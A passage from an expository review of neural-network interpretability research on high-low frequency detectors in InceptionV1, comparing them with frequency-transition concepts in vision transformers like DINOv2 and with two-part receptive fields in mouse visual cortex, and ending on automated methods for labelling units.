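Its response to a transition in direction φ is then roughly proportional to cos(φ − θ). It falls to half its peak when the two directions are 60 degrees apart and reaches zero at 90 degrees. Beyond that the total is negative, and rectification sets the response to zero. This circuit is idealized, and the real tuning curves need not follow a cosine.

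*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the high-low circuit as a simple example of equivariance, where rotating the image has the same effect as switching from one unit to another in the family. The paper also reports a circuit whose weights form the same kind of rotating pattern, but with inputs and outputs exchanged. In that circuit, colour-contrast detectors for different directions combine into a unit that responds to one colour surrounded by another and has no preferred direction.

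### Boundary detectors in mixed3b

High-low frequency detectors send their outputs to the next layer, mixed3b. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units there by the square root of the sum of their squared weights from all the detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. Other strongly connected units respond to bumps, lines, curves, textures or hourglass shapes.

This supports the view that the network uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries, but the count doesn't include the share of all mixed3b units that detect boundaries. If that share is close to 40 percent, eight out of twenty is unremarkable. A large weight also has little effect if the detector behind it is seldom active.

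The pattern of the weights is more informative than the count. Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. It has a vertical line of positive weights from detectors for high frequency on the left and a similar line from detectors for high frequency on the right, so it responds to a vertical frequency transition of either polarity. In the row-of-pixels example, a detector and its mirror image give

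ReLU(D) + ReLU(−D) = |D|

which is 1 for fine beside coarse in either order and 0 when both sides are the same. Schubert and colleagues show similar weights for three other object boundary detectors, units 376, 368 and 151. One of these, unit 376, is the boundary unit that Gorton split into a general feature and a fur-specific one. The weights don't show whether frequency transitions contribute to one of those features or to both.

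Ignoring polarity makes sense for finding objects, since an animal's left and right outlines have opposite polarities when the background is blurred. The network combines some other mirrored features in the same way. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways inhibit each other and then feed units that respond to both orientations. Bozoukov found separate mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals, both of which connect to an animal-face feature in mixed4c.

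Boundary detectors combine frequency transitions with ordinary edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* gives a reason this mixture would help. Boundaries between objects often involve changes in both texture and average brightness, and using both cues locates the boundaries more accurately.

High-low frequency detectors are also useful as inhibitory inputs. Unit 314, which responds to double boundaries, has strong negative weights from detectors for transitions at certain angles and places. Such a transition would suggest a boundary where the object should continue, which is evidence against a double boundary.

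Unit 345 also shows that expanded weights can be very misleading. Unit 89 in conv2d2 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, but its influence nearly disappears when the weights are multiplied through both layers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to polarity. Fine detail on the left excites one detector and inhibits its mirror image, so the two paths cancel in the expanded weights. In the real network, rectification removes the negative values, so the excitation reaches unit 345. A near-zero expanded weight therefore doesn't mean that one unit has no effect on another. To find such cases, the paper suggests measuring the gradient for particular images or factorizing the gradients over many images.

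### Other convolutional networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in several other networks. The table lists the layers where they found them, with depth as the layer's index divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

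These detectors are individual units, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. Each network has a family that covers the full 360 degrees, although the exact orientations vary. The depths agree closely, but AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so its figure couldn't be much closer to 33 percent. *Zoom In* also shows examples from VGG19.

Different circuits could produce similar responses, so the weights matter here too. One-sided NMF recovered an HF-factor and an LF-factor in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again with nearly opposite spatial weights. This is the best answer to the worry about InceptionV1's bottleneck. However, the matching units and the factors don't all come from the same networks, since the units come from InceptionV4 and the factors from InceptionV3.

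Nearly all these networks learned from ImageNet, where photographs often have a sharp subject against a blurred background. A version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, is therefore a useful comparison. Schubert and colleagues found only candidate detectors in it, for three directions (down-up, left-right and up-down). They expect most practical datasets to produce the detectors but accept that an artificial dataset might not.

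In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for recurring features "anecdotal". They wanted researchers to characterise features rigorously in many networks and show that the same weights connect them over several layers. The factorizations partly do this for one set of connections in a few networks. A systematic count would also need to include how often the detectors fail to appear, for instance when researchers train the same architecture from different random weights.

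Anyone repeating the work on InceptionV1 also has to check that their copy of the network matches the original. Gorton found that a widely used PyTorch version had small differences in a normalization layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour.

### Tests that change the network

Researchers can test an explanation they get from reading the weights by changing those weights. For curve detectors, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built an artificial network in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by setting its weights by hand. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, over a range of sizes and orientations. Schubert and colleagues report no such reconstruction of high-low frequency detectors, although the circuit for these detectors seems simpler.

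A program could also remove connections and check whether a detector still responds as before. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) finds small sets of connections that closely reproduce a chosen feature's responses. In AlexNet, it reduced the circuit for one unit in the third convolutional layer to a diagram whose strongest path detects a magenta dot on the right. Pruning is a stricter test than expanded weights because the pruned network still applies every rectification. If the two-factor account is right, a high-low frequency detector should keep most of its response when only its fine- and coarse-texture inputs remain.

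No published study seems to have removed all fifteen high-low frequency detectors and measured the effect on classification. The damage could be concentrated in a few classes, as in the ski-resort experiment. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that removing two units together often does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because each can partly replace the other. In shallow layers, removing filters selective for orientation does more harm than removing unselective ones. High-low frequency detectors are shallow and selective for orientation, which is a reason to suspect that they matter, though those experiments didn't test them.

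Choosing units by the size of their weights wouldn't answer the question either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided the units in three networks into ten groups by weight, removed one group at a time and retrained the network. Two ResNets recovered from losing any group except the one with the largest weights, which left them near 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. But retraining tests whether a network can learn to work without certain units, and a network might recover fully from losing high-low frequency detectors even if it normally relies on them.

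*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* starts from the classes instead, pruning AlexNet separately for each one. On a test of how well a circuit can replace the full network, the median circuit needed only 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the network's score. Since AlexNet has high-low frequency detectors, researchers could check which categories' circuits retain them.

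The circuit can also be tested without measuring classification. Removing all fifteen detectors from InceptionV1 should weaken unit 345's response to a vertical frequency transition with matched brightness on both sides. Its response to a plain border between black and white should change much less, because ordinary edge detectors would still support it. Removing fifteen other mixed3a units with similar average activity would provide a control.

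## Frequency transitions as a cue in vision transformers

The networks in which Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors are all convolutional. Vision transformers might lack anything similar, because self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information, tends to smooth differences between patches, such as frequency transitions.

### Attention as smoothing

For each patch, attention computes a weighted average over all the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose two patches have the values 4 and 0, and each patch's average uses a weight of 0.75 for its own value and 0.25 for the other's. The averages are 3 and 1. A second round gives 2.5 and 1.5. The mean stays at 2, but the difference between the patches halves with each round.

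Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that repeated averaging of this kind ends in a constant, whatever the patches contain. They describe attention as a low-pass filter in the strict sense that only the constant part counts as low frequency.

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured the effect in trained networks. They took the Fourier transform of the feature maps and compared the fastest variation across positions with the constant part. In a vision transformer, attention layers almost always weakened the fast variation, except in the early layers, where they strengthened it. The layers that process each patch separately also strengthened it. A ResNet tended to amplify fast variation.

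Window size explains part of this contrast. *SPANet* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compared four trained networks and found the most high-frequency content in ConvNeXt's convolutions and the least in a transformer whose attention covers the whole image. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, fell in between. In *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), simulated convolutions also behaved more like low-pass filters as their windows grew. Those simulations used random weights, so they don't show what training does.

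### Why smoothing isn't inevitable

A transformer adds the result of attention to what each patch already had, after multiplying it by learned weights that can be negative. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analyse the update

X_new = X + A X H

where X holds the patches' values, A the attention weights and H the learned weights. With a single channel, H is just a number. In the example above, H = 1 turns 4 and 0 into 7 and 1. The difference was twice the mean and is now only 1.5 times the mean, so the update smooths. With H = −0.5, the new values are 2.5 and −0.5, and the difference is three times the mean. Subtracting a blurred copy sharpens the map, much as a sharpening filter does in photo software.

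Wang and colleagues had also considered the added connection and concluded that deeper transformers inevitably dilute high frequencies. Dovonon and colleagues show that whether this happens depends on the learned weights. Four transformers trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, but a small one trained on CIFAR became less smooth. Their theory assumes the same attention and weights in every layer, so it shows what can happen more than what a particular network will do.

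Attention weights also depend on what the patches contain. If patches of gravel attend mostly to gravel and patches of sky mostly to sky, averaging smooths each region but preserves the difference between them. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes an attention head that could help with this, because in images of stripes it separated patches by the stripes' frequency and angle.

### Fine detail in the image

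In these studies, "high frequency" mostly means rapid variation from patch to patch, not fine detail in the image. A coarse map can still mark where fine detail occurs, so smoothing the map of a "fine texture" feature over a field of gravel would mainly blur the gravel's boundary. Smoothing therefore removes more information about where a frequency transition occurs than about the texture on either side.

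*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that low-pass filtering the input images reduced ImageNet accuracy more for convolutional networks than for transformers, so the transformers depended less on fine detail.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much image detail survives inside transformers, and their results seem to conflict. In *ResVision* (2026), each token is a list of numbers that represents a region of 32 by 32 pixels. The study tested how well a linear readout could reconstruct the waves in that region from its token. After the first projection, the readout recovered at least half the variance for waves of up to 16 cycles per token, the highest frequency that 32 pixels can represent. After the full encoder, it did so only up to 0.77 cycles per token.

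In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) instead predicted the share of an image's energy in each of twelve frequency bands. For DINOv2, a 2023 successor to DINO, the average correlation between predicted and true shares was 0.375 after the first projection, 0.754 in the middle layer, 0.595 in the last layer's patches and 0.508 at the output.

The two results are compatible because reconstructing a wave requires knowing where its crests are, but measuring its energy does not. A token can indicate that a region has fine stripes without recording where each stripe lies. Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low first score to the small area of each patch. Another likely reason is that the first projection is linear, so its output changes sign when the pattern does, whereas a measure of energy stays the same.

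The energy shares describe the whole image, so they can't reveal a transition, but they suggest that the middle layers are a good place to look for one.

### A dictionary of concepts for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 to obtain a dictionary of 32,000 concepts. DINOv2 represents each image with 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. Of these tokens, 256 stand for patches, one summarises the image, and four are registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch. The autoencoder used about eight concepts per token and explained more than 88 percent of the variance. To make the concepts more stable between training runs, the team required each concept's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

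They then asked which concepts matter for classification, segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category) and depth estimation. For each task, a linear layer called a head reads DINOv2's activations. If a token contains concept i with strength z_i and direction d_i, and the head has weights w_j for output j, the output is approximately

Σ_i z_i (d_i · w_j)

The importance of concept i for that output is its average contribution:

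E(z_i) (d_i · w_j)

For example, a concept with an average strength of 0.2 and an alignment of 3 with the head scores 0.6. One with an average strength of 0.01 and an alignment of 10 scores 0.1, although it may have a larger effect in the few images that contain it. The measure therefore favours common concepts. It also describes heads trained on top of DINOv2, so it shows what information is available for a task, not how DINOv2 uses that information internally.

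Classification used a wide range of concepts, while segmentation and depth estimation each used a narrower group. Fel and colleagues report that there was often little overlap between the concepts used for different tasks.

### Border concepts

The top 50 concepts for segmentation were all active along the contours of objects, such as animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Their directions were close together in the dictionary.

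A concept's activity along a contour doesn't show what the concept responds to. A border concept active around a rabbit could be responding to a change in brightness, to fur meeting blurred grass, or to the network's recognition of a rabbit.

The location where a concept is active can be misleading about what the concept depends on. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object. The team masked random parts of the images and found that these "Elsewhere" concepts still depended mainly on the object. A similar masking test on border concepts, combined with blurring one side of the contour, could show which of them need a frequency transition.

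### Three families of depth concepts

Fel and colleagues tested the 100 concepts most important for depth estimation with five image alterations: local median filtering, blur of the whole image, high-pass filtering, soft edge enhancement and geometric warping. They recorded how each concept's activation changed, plotted concepts with similar changes near one another, and identified three clusters.

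| Family | Most sensitive to | Apparent cue |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Warping and high-pass filtering | Perspective lines and converging structures |
| Shadows | Median filtering | Soft lighting gradients and cast shadows |
| Local frequency transitions | Blur and median filtering | Abrupt changes in spatial detail or texture |

Fel and colleagues cite the work on high-low frequency detectors for the third family. They don't say how many of the 100 concepts belong to that family, and they note that many concepts have mixed sensitivities.

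The alterations are weak evidence that these concepts detect transitions, because a concept that responds to fine detail regardless of its surroundings would also be sensitive to blur and median filtering. The label must therefore rest largely on the images that activate the concepts. Fel and colleagues also compare this family with "bokeh" concepts, named after the soft blur of an unfocused background. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives a bokeh feature in ResNet-50 as an example of a low-frequency detector. Such a detector could respond to a blurred region without a sharp one next to it.

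The shadow label is also uncertain. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes fine texture as well as small shadows and can leave a large shadow mostly intact.

DINOv2 also seems to represent blur for the image as a whole. Hundreds of concepts were active only in the registers, and some responded to motion blur or depth-of-field effects. A depth head that reads only patches couldn't use these concepts directly.

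### Why blur and texture indicate distance

A camera lens focuses sharply at one distance, s₀. A point at another distance s spreads into a disc on the sensor with diameter

c = A · f/(s₀ − f) · |s − s₀|/s

where A is the width of the lens opening and f is the focal length. Take a 50-millimetre lens with a 25-millimetre opening, focused at 2 metres. A point 4 metres away produces a disc 0.32 millimetres wide. On a sensor 36 millimetres wide, that is about 2 pixels once the image has been shrunk to 224 pixels.

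A point 1.33 metres away produces a disc of the same size, so blur alone doesn't show whether something is in front of the focused surface or behind it. The border between the two surfaces can help, because it belongs to the nearer one. A bird in focus has a crisp outline against blurred trees, while a leaf close to the lens has a soft outline even if the wall behind it is sharp. To tell which side is nearer, a network would have to combine the polarity of the frequency transition with the sharpness of the border.

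Texture provides a separate cue, since the same pattern looks finer from further away. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes a 224-pixel-wide picture of a wall whose pattern repeats every 4 centimetres, the pattern repeats about every 3.9 pixels from 2 metres away. From 4 metres, it repeats every 1.9 pixels, which is too fine for the image to represent, so the wall looks evenly grey. Greater distance can therefore raise the frequency of a texture and then remove the texture. A gradual change in frequency often means that a surface recedes, as on a pebble beach, and an abrupt one may mean that one object hides another.

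Blur and texture can both mislead about depth. A poster of a landscape reproduces the landscape's blur and texture but is flat. A wall may change from small tiles to smooth plaster without any change in depth. Portrait software adds blur where it estimates the background to be, and someone can blur a number plate that is no further away than the rest of the car. Conversely, a large step in depth may produce no change in blur, because a phone's small lens keeps most of a scene in focus.

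### Local and global concepts

Judging depth from a frequency transition requires information about neighbouring regions, and some newer autoencoders relate concepts at different spatial scales. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one autoencoder on patches and another on the representation of the whole image. They then learn a table C that predicts the global concepts from the local ones:

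z_global ≈ ReLU(C z̄_local + b)

Here z̄_local combines each local concept's strengths over all positions, and b is a constant offset. The entries of C can't be negative, and most are zero, so each global concept depends on a few local ones. For example, a global concept for birds might depend on local concepts for wings and heads.

They tested the method on CLIP, using photographs in which people had labelled the parts of objects. With the better type of autoencoder, the learned table matched the known object-part relations with an F1 score of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for a table based on how often concepts occur together.

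To represent a frequency transition, the method would need an existing local concept for it. Combining strengths over all positions discards the arrangement, so "sharp texture" and "smooth blur" contribute the same amount whether they are side by side or at opposite ends of the image. The table also cannot have negative entries, so it cannot represent fine detail on the wrong side as evidence against a transition, whereas the weights of InceptionV1's detectors do.

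### Comparison with the convolutional detectors

InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are single units, and researchers have measured their preferred orientation and traced their inputs. DINOv2's depth concepts are learned directions spread over many units, so a search through single units could easily miss them. The evidence that the depth concepts respond to transitions is also weaker, because none of the five alterations reverses which side has the fine detail.

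Fel and colleagues found that some pairs of concepts in the dictionary have nearly opposite directions, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. A frequency transition and its mirror image might also form such a pair, which would be evidence of polarity. Half-sharp, half-blurred images like those proposed for TCAV could test this.

The evidence about use also differs, because the InceptionV1 detectors feed units in the same network that respond to object boundaries, while the evidence in DINOv2 comes from a depth head trained afterwards. The two uses are compatible, since depth usually changes abruptly where one object hides another. The small overlap between tasks suggests that the segmentation and depth heads rely on different concepts, but two concepts can carry much of the same information, and each head may favour a different one.

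## Neurons in mouse visual cortex that respond to frequency boundaries

The methods that revealed high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 don't carry over directly to a living brain, because researchers can seldom trace the connections into a neuron and can show an animal only a few thousand images in a session. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) worked around these limits by training an artificial network to imitate neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They used the network to find images that would excite each neuron, then showed those images to the same mice. Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field, and one part usually preferred finer detail than the other.

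### Recording, prediction and testing

Awake mice with their heads held still saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. Their neurons carried a protein that glows when a cell is active, so a microscope could record thousands of neurons at once. Overnight, the team trained four small convolutional networks to predict the responses. Each network had three convolutional layers shared across all the neurons, and separate weights for predicting each neuron's response from the layers' output. Other parts of the network accounted for eye movements, pupil size and running.

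A neuron's response varies even when the image doesn't, so no model can predict it perfectly. The team showed 100 of the photographs ten times each, kept them out of the training, and computed

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

where CC_abs is the correlation between predicted and recorded average responses, and CC_max is the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise. A neuron with a correlation of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.7 would score 0.71, which was the median over 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, the model missed roughly half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron.

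The next step resembles feature visualization. For each neuron, the program found a single most exciting image. It then made 20 noisy copies of that image and altered them to minimise

(1/20) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ min d(I_i, I_j)

where r_i is the predicted response to image I_i and r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting image. The first term reaches zero when every image should give at least 85 percent of the best response. The second rewards the distance d, measured pixel by pixel, between the two most similar images in the set. Rewarding the average distance instead could have produced a few clusters of near-duplicates. Ding and colleagues call the results varied exciting inputs. What stays the same across a neuron's 20 images is what the neuron requires, and what changes is what it tolerates.

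The following day, the team showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the most exciting image, a little less than the predicted 85 percent. The team also showed control images that were closer to the most exciting image than the varied images were, but differed from it in random ways. These produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied images, so the neurons tolerate particular changes, not all small ones.

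Neurons could appear tolerant to differences between images simply because the mouse's eyesight is too poor to detect them. To check this, the team trained a classifier to distinguish pairs of varied images using the activity of the whole V1 population. It was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### A receptive field in two parts

Textbooks describe two main types of neuron in V1. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation at an exact position. A complex cell has similar preferences but still responds if the stripes shift. In tests on simulated cells, the procedure produced nearly identical images for a simple cell and images of the same stripes in different positions for a complex cell.

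Some mouse neurons matched one of these types. In many others, one part of the receptive field showed the same pattern in all 20 images, while the rest looked like different crops from a single sheet of texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building images from the formula

image = m_V T + m_F B

where T is a random crop of a texture optimized for the neuron, B is its most exciting image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts. They also made images from texture alone and images with one part missing or wrong. The table shows the responses they recorded in mice.

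| Image | Recorded response |
|---|---|
| Texture in the variable part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Texture over the whole receptive field | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Most exciting image with the fixed part masked | 74% of the response to the full image |
| Most exciting image with the variable part masked | 33% of the response to the full image |
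| Two-part image with a random photograph in the fixed part | 55% of the response to the two-part image |
| Two-part image with another neuron's texture | 74% of the response to the two-part image |

The two-part images worked almost as well as the unconstrained ones, although the formula gives the program far less freedom. The texture contributes most of the response, and the fixed pattern strengthens it but isn't strictly necessary. A wrong pattern in the fixed part may be worse than no pattern, much as fine detail on the wrong side inhibits a high-low frequency detector. However, the 55 and 74 percent figures have different baselines, and the masking left some of the hidden part visible.

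In nine of the 14 mice, the team chose neurons with relatively varied images for these tests. They report similar results for neurons chosen at random from those with reliable responses that the model predicted well. Image variation ranged continuously from nearly none to almost as much as in a complex cell, so "two-part" describes a range of neurons better than a separate cell type.

### Preferences for frequency and boundaries

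The evidence about frequency and boundaries comes mainly from the model and covers 1,200 randomly chosen neurons from six mice. The team first compared the frequency content of the fixed and variable parts. Because small patches are hard to analyse directly, the team filled the fixed part with more of each neuron's preferred texture and checked whether the median frequency of the whole image rose. It did for 76.5 percent of the neurons, so the variable part usually preferred the higher frequency.

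Two parts of an image almost always differ somewhat in frequency, so the finding is how often the variable part has the higher frequency. The simulated simple and complex cells showed at most a marginal difference. This suggests that the procedure doesn't create the bias by itself, but the check is incomplete because each simulated cell prefers one frequency throughout its receptive field.

The evidence from photographs was weaker. When the team inserted patches of bird photographs into the fixed part, coarser patches tended to raise the predicted response, but the median correlation between frequency and response was only −0.14. In the variable part, finer patches tended to raise the response, with a median correlation of 0.09. Other properties of a patch evidently matter more than its median frequency.

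To test for boundaries, the team used a set of bird photographs in which people had marked the outline of each bird. They replaced the bird and the background with striped gratings to make four equal-sized groups of images: one with the same grating everywhere, and three in which the gratings differed in frequency, orientation, or both. Then they found the crop that most excited each model neuron.

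| Most exciting crop | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a difference in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Boundary with a difference in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with differences in both | 38.3% |
| Any of these boundaries | 99.1% |

By contrast, 83.3 percent of the simulated simple cells and 75 percent of the simulated complex cells preferred a single grating. The finer grating tended to lie in the variable part whether it filled the bird or the background. These neurons' responses therefore seem to depend more on polarity than on which side is the object, although about a quarter of the neurons showed the opposite tendency.

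This test includes controls that the published tests of high-low frequency detectors lack. The gratings had equal contrast and average brightness, and the team blurred the border between them. But the coarsest gratings repeated only once every 58 degrees of the visual field, so the part inside a receptive field could still be lighter or darker than its neighbour. A search through millions of images could find crops where such a brightness edge increases the neuron's response.

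The 99.1 percent is also less extreme than it looks. Three of the four groups were designed to contain boundaries, so the top crop for a neuron with no preference would come from one of those groups 75 percent of the time. Because only the top crop counts, the result doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds slightly more to boundaries from one that responds only to boundaries.

Team member Alexander Ecker says in the Bernstein Network press release *How mice see* (2026) that experiments in mouse brains confirmed the properties the model had predicted. The experiments did confirm the two-part structure, and the images that excited the mouse neurons often contained a frequency difference. But the team ran the grating test only in the model. Showing the gratings to mice, with the fine and coarse sides in both arrangements, would test the preference for frequency transitions directly.

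### Other explanations for the two parts

Many visual neurons have a central region that drives them and a surround that adjusts the response. The team mapped the central region by flashing small dots at 81 positions and found that it had no consistent spatial relationship with either the fixed or the variable part. This matters because the finding would add little to existing knowledge if the fixed part were simply the centre and the variable part the surround.

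Eye movements could make a neuron seem to tolerate shifts. When the eye moves, the neuron's receptive field moves across the screen, so the same image can fall on a different part of the receptive field from one trial to the next. The network corrects for this imperfectly, so the team trained separate models on trials with little and with much eye movement. The strictest selection kept only about a third of the trials, and the results were much the same.

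A third concern is that the microscope may have mixed the light from two neighbouring cells, one that needs a fixed pattern and one that tolerates shifts, which could look like a single two-part neuron. Electrical probes in six other mice gave similar results, but this replication isn't fully independent, because the best model of the electrical recordings started from layers trained on the microscope data. A 2025 preprint of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, adds that signals known to mix several cells did score higher on both measures of tolerance, so the concern was reasonable. Among single cells, however, the scores had no relation to signs of contamination.

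The preprint also reports model tests of two rival descriptions. Allowing shifts in both parts reduced the response to 69 percent of that for the two-part images. Letting the fixed pattern and the texture overlap across the whole receptive field reduced it to 88 percent and made the images less varied. The second reduction is fairly small, so the evidence for a clean spatial division is weaker than the evidence that one part tolerates shifts and the other does not.

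### Connections between the neurons

Ding and colleagues also studied how shift tolerance might arise. They used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with an electron microscopy map of their connections. From it they obtained 706 connected pairs of neurons, with 19 neurons on the sending side.

Each neuron received a tolerance score on a scale where an ideal simple cell gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending one. In pairs whose branches passed within 5 micrometres of each other without connecting, the difference was 0.14. This fits the old theory that the brain builds tolerant neurons by combining less tolerant ones, but the gap between connected and unconnected pairs is small and is based on few sending neurons. The result also doesn't show which inputs supply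 the fine texture and which supply the coarse pattern, whereas the weights of high-low frequency detectors do.

### Comparison with high-low frequency detectors

Ding and colleagues write that their neurons closely parallel the units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Both have a divided receptive field with higher frequency on one side, and both are linked to boundaries. The InceptionV1 detectors feed boundary units in the next layer, while images with boundaries strongly excite the model neurons in the mouse study.

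The most important difference is shift tolerance. A mouse neuron responds to different crops of the fine texture but requires a particular pattern in the coarse part. The two-factor account of the InceptionV1 circuit describes general detectors for both fine and coarse texture, which suggests that the units tolerate shifts in both. The two systems may really differ, but nobody seems to have generated varied exciting inputs for the InceptionV1 units, and some of those units might also require a fixed coarse pattern.

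High-low frequency detectors make up only about 6 percent of the units in mixed3a, whereas about three quarters of the sampled mouse neurons preferred finer detail in the variable part. The mouse criterion is much looser, since any reliable difference in median frequency counts, so this result does not mean that three quarters of these neurons are high-low frequency detectors.

Researchers also measured the two systems differently. The mouse study has no counterpart to the tuning curves for the InceptionV1 units. The preprint's results section describes no direct comparison, although Ding and colleagues write in the abstract that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, which sounds like one. Their discussion relies on the earlier work on InceptionV1, and the published abstract omits the sentence about artificial units.

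Researchers could make a direct comparison fairly easily by running the same image synthesis and the same bird-shaped grating tests on all 256 units in mixed3a, then measuring how those units respond to the images made for mouse neurons.

### Boundaries and the behaviour of mice

A neuron that prefers boundaries doesn't necessarily help the animal separate objects from their backgrounds. In *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a square. When the square and its background had stripes at right angles to each other, the mice reached 88 percent accuracy within a week. When both had naturalistic textures and the square was visible only because it moved in the opposite direction to the background, the mice reached about 71 percent after 13 days. Two monkeys exceeded 90 percent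 on every version of the task in their first session.

With a slower training programme, three of four mice learned the naturalistic version of the task, but they did so by memorising the pictures. Their accuracy fell to about 60 percent on new textures, where chance is 50 percent, and they did just as well on the old textures without motion as with it. Luongo and colleagues also found no neurons in mouse visual cortex that signalled figures or border ownership regardless of texture, as some neurons in monkeys do.

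These results don't contradict Ding and colleagues' findings, because the experiments never used a difference in spatial frequency as the cue. In the naturalistic version, the square and the background had the same mix of frequencies, so a neuron tuned to frequency transitions would have had little to respond to. But the results make "boundary detector" a risky label. A shirt pocket can have a sharp change of texture at its edge without being a separate object, and neurons that respond to such changes could help a mouse tell textures apart without helping it find the edges of objects.

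### Why both systems might have this feature

Olah and colleagues propose that similar features form in different networks trained on different tasks, which they call universality. If mouse neurons and InceptionV1 units both respond preferentially to frequency transitions, universality might extend to brains. They might share this response because objects often differ from their backgrounds in texture, so detecting the difference could help any system that learns from natural scenes.

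The resemblance alone can't establish this explanation, because the two systems also share a basic design in which early stages apply small filters and later ones combine the results over larger areas. That design might often produce units that respond most strongly to different frequencies in different places, whatever the images contain and whether or not such units are useful. The resemblance does count against the narrower idea that the feature exists only because photographers blur their backgrounds, since laboratory mice don't grow up looking at photographs.

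Untrained networks could help separate these explanations. If units with random weights also preferred the bird-shaped boundaries and had finer detail in the more tolerant part, the network's design alone might account for much of the resemblance. If only trained units did so, researchers could vary the training images and see which change makes the feature disappear. For instance, they could use scenes that are sharp throughout, or scenes in which objects and backgrounds have similar textures.

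## Giving frequency-sensitive features a label and testing it

People needed a long, close study to describe fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1. Modern networks have tens of thousands of units, and sparse autoencoders add many more directions, so several teams have written programs that produce the labels. Most start from the images that activate a unit most strongly. They work best when the unit responds to an object, and frequency transitions are hard for them to label.

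### From captions to experiments

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which learns from people how to describe units. It represents each unit by 15 images that activate it strongly, with the active regions marked. People described such sets for about 20,000 units in seven networks, and the team trained a captioning model on their answers. To choose a description d for a set of images E, MILAN maximises

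log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these images as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit, and λ is 0.2. The second term favours descriptions that people seldom use. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 in general, while "fur beside a smooth area" has 0.15 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.15 and −0.52, so the more specific description wins.

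Unlike Network Dissection, which uses a fixed list of concepts, MILAN can describe where things are, as in its label "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It made mistakes, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes described the surroundings of the marked region. Its descriptions matched people's more closely than Network Dissection's labels did. But Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that agreement with people's descriptions is a weak standard, because people who see only the top images can't describe the rest of a unit's behaviour.

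Other methods choose a label from a list. CLIP-Dissect can start from the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image in a large collection, and the program picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. INVERT uses images with class labels and looks for a class whose images activate the unit more strongly than other images do. It can also combine classes with "and", "or" and "not". For a high-low frequency detector, INVERT might return "hummingbird or microphone". Photographers often show these in sharp focus against a blurred background, but the label leaves out the focus and the blur.

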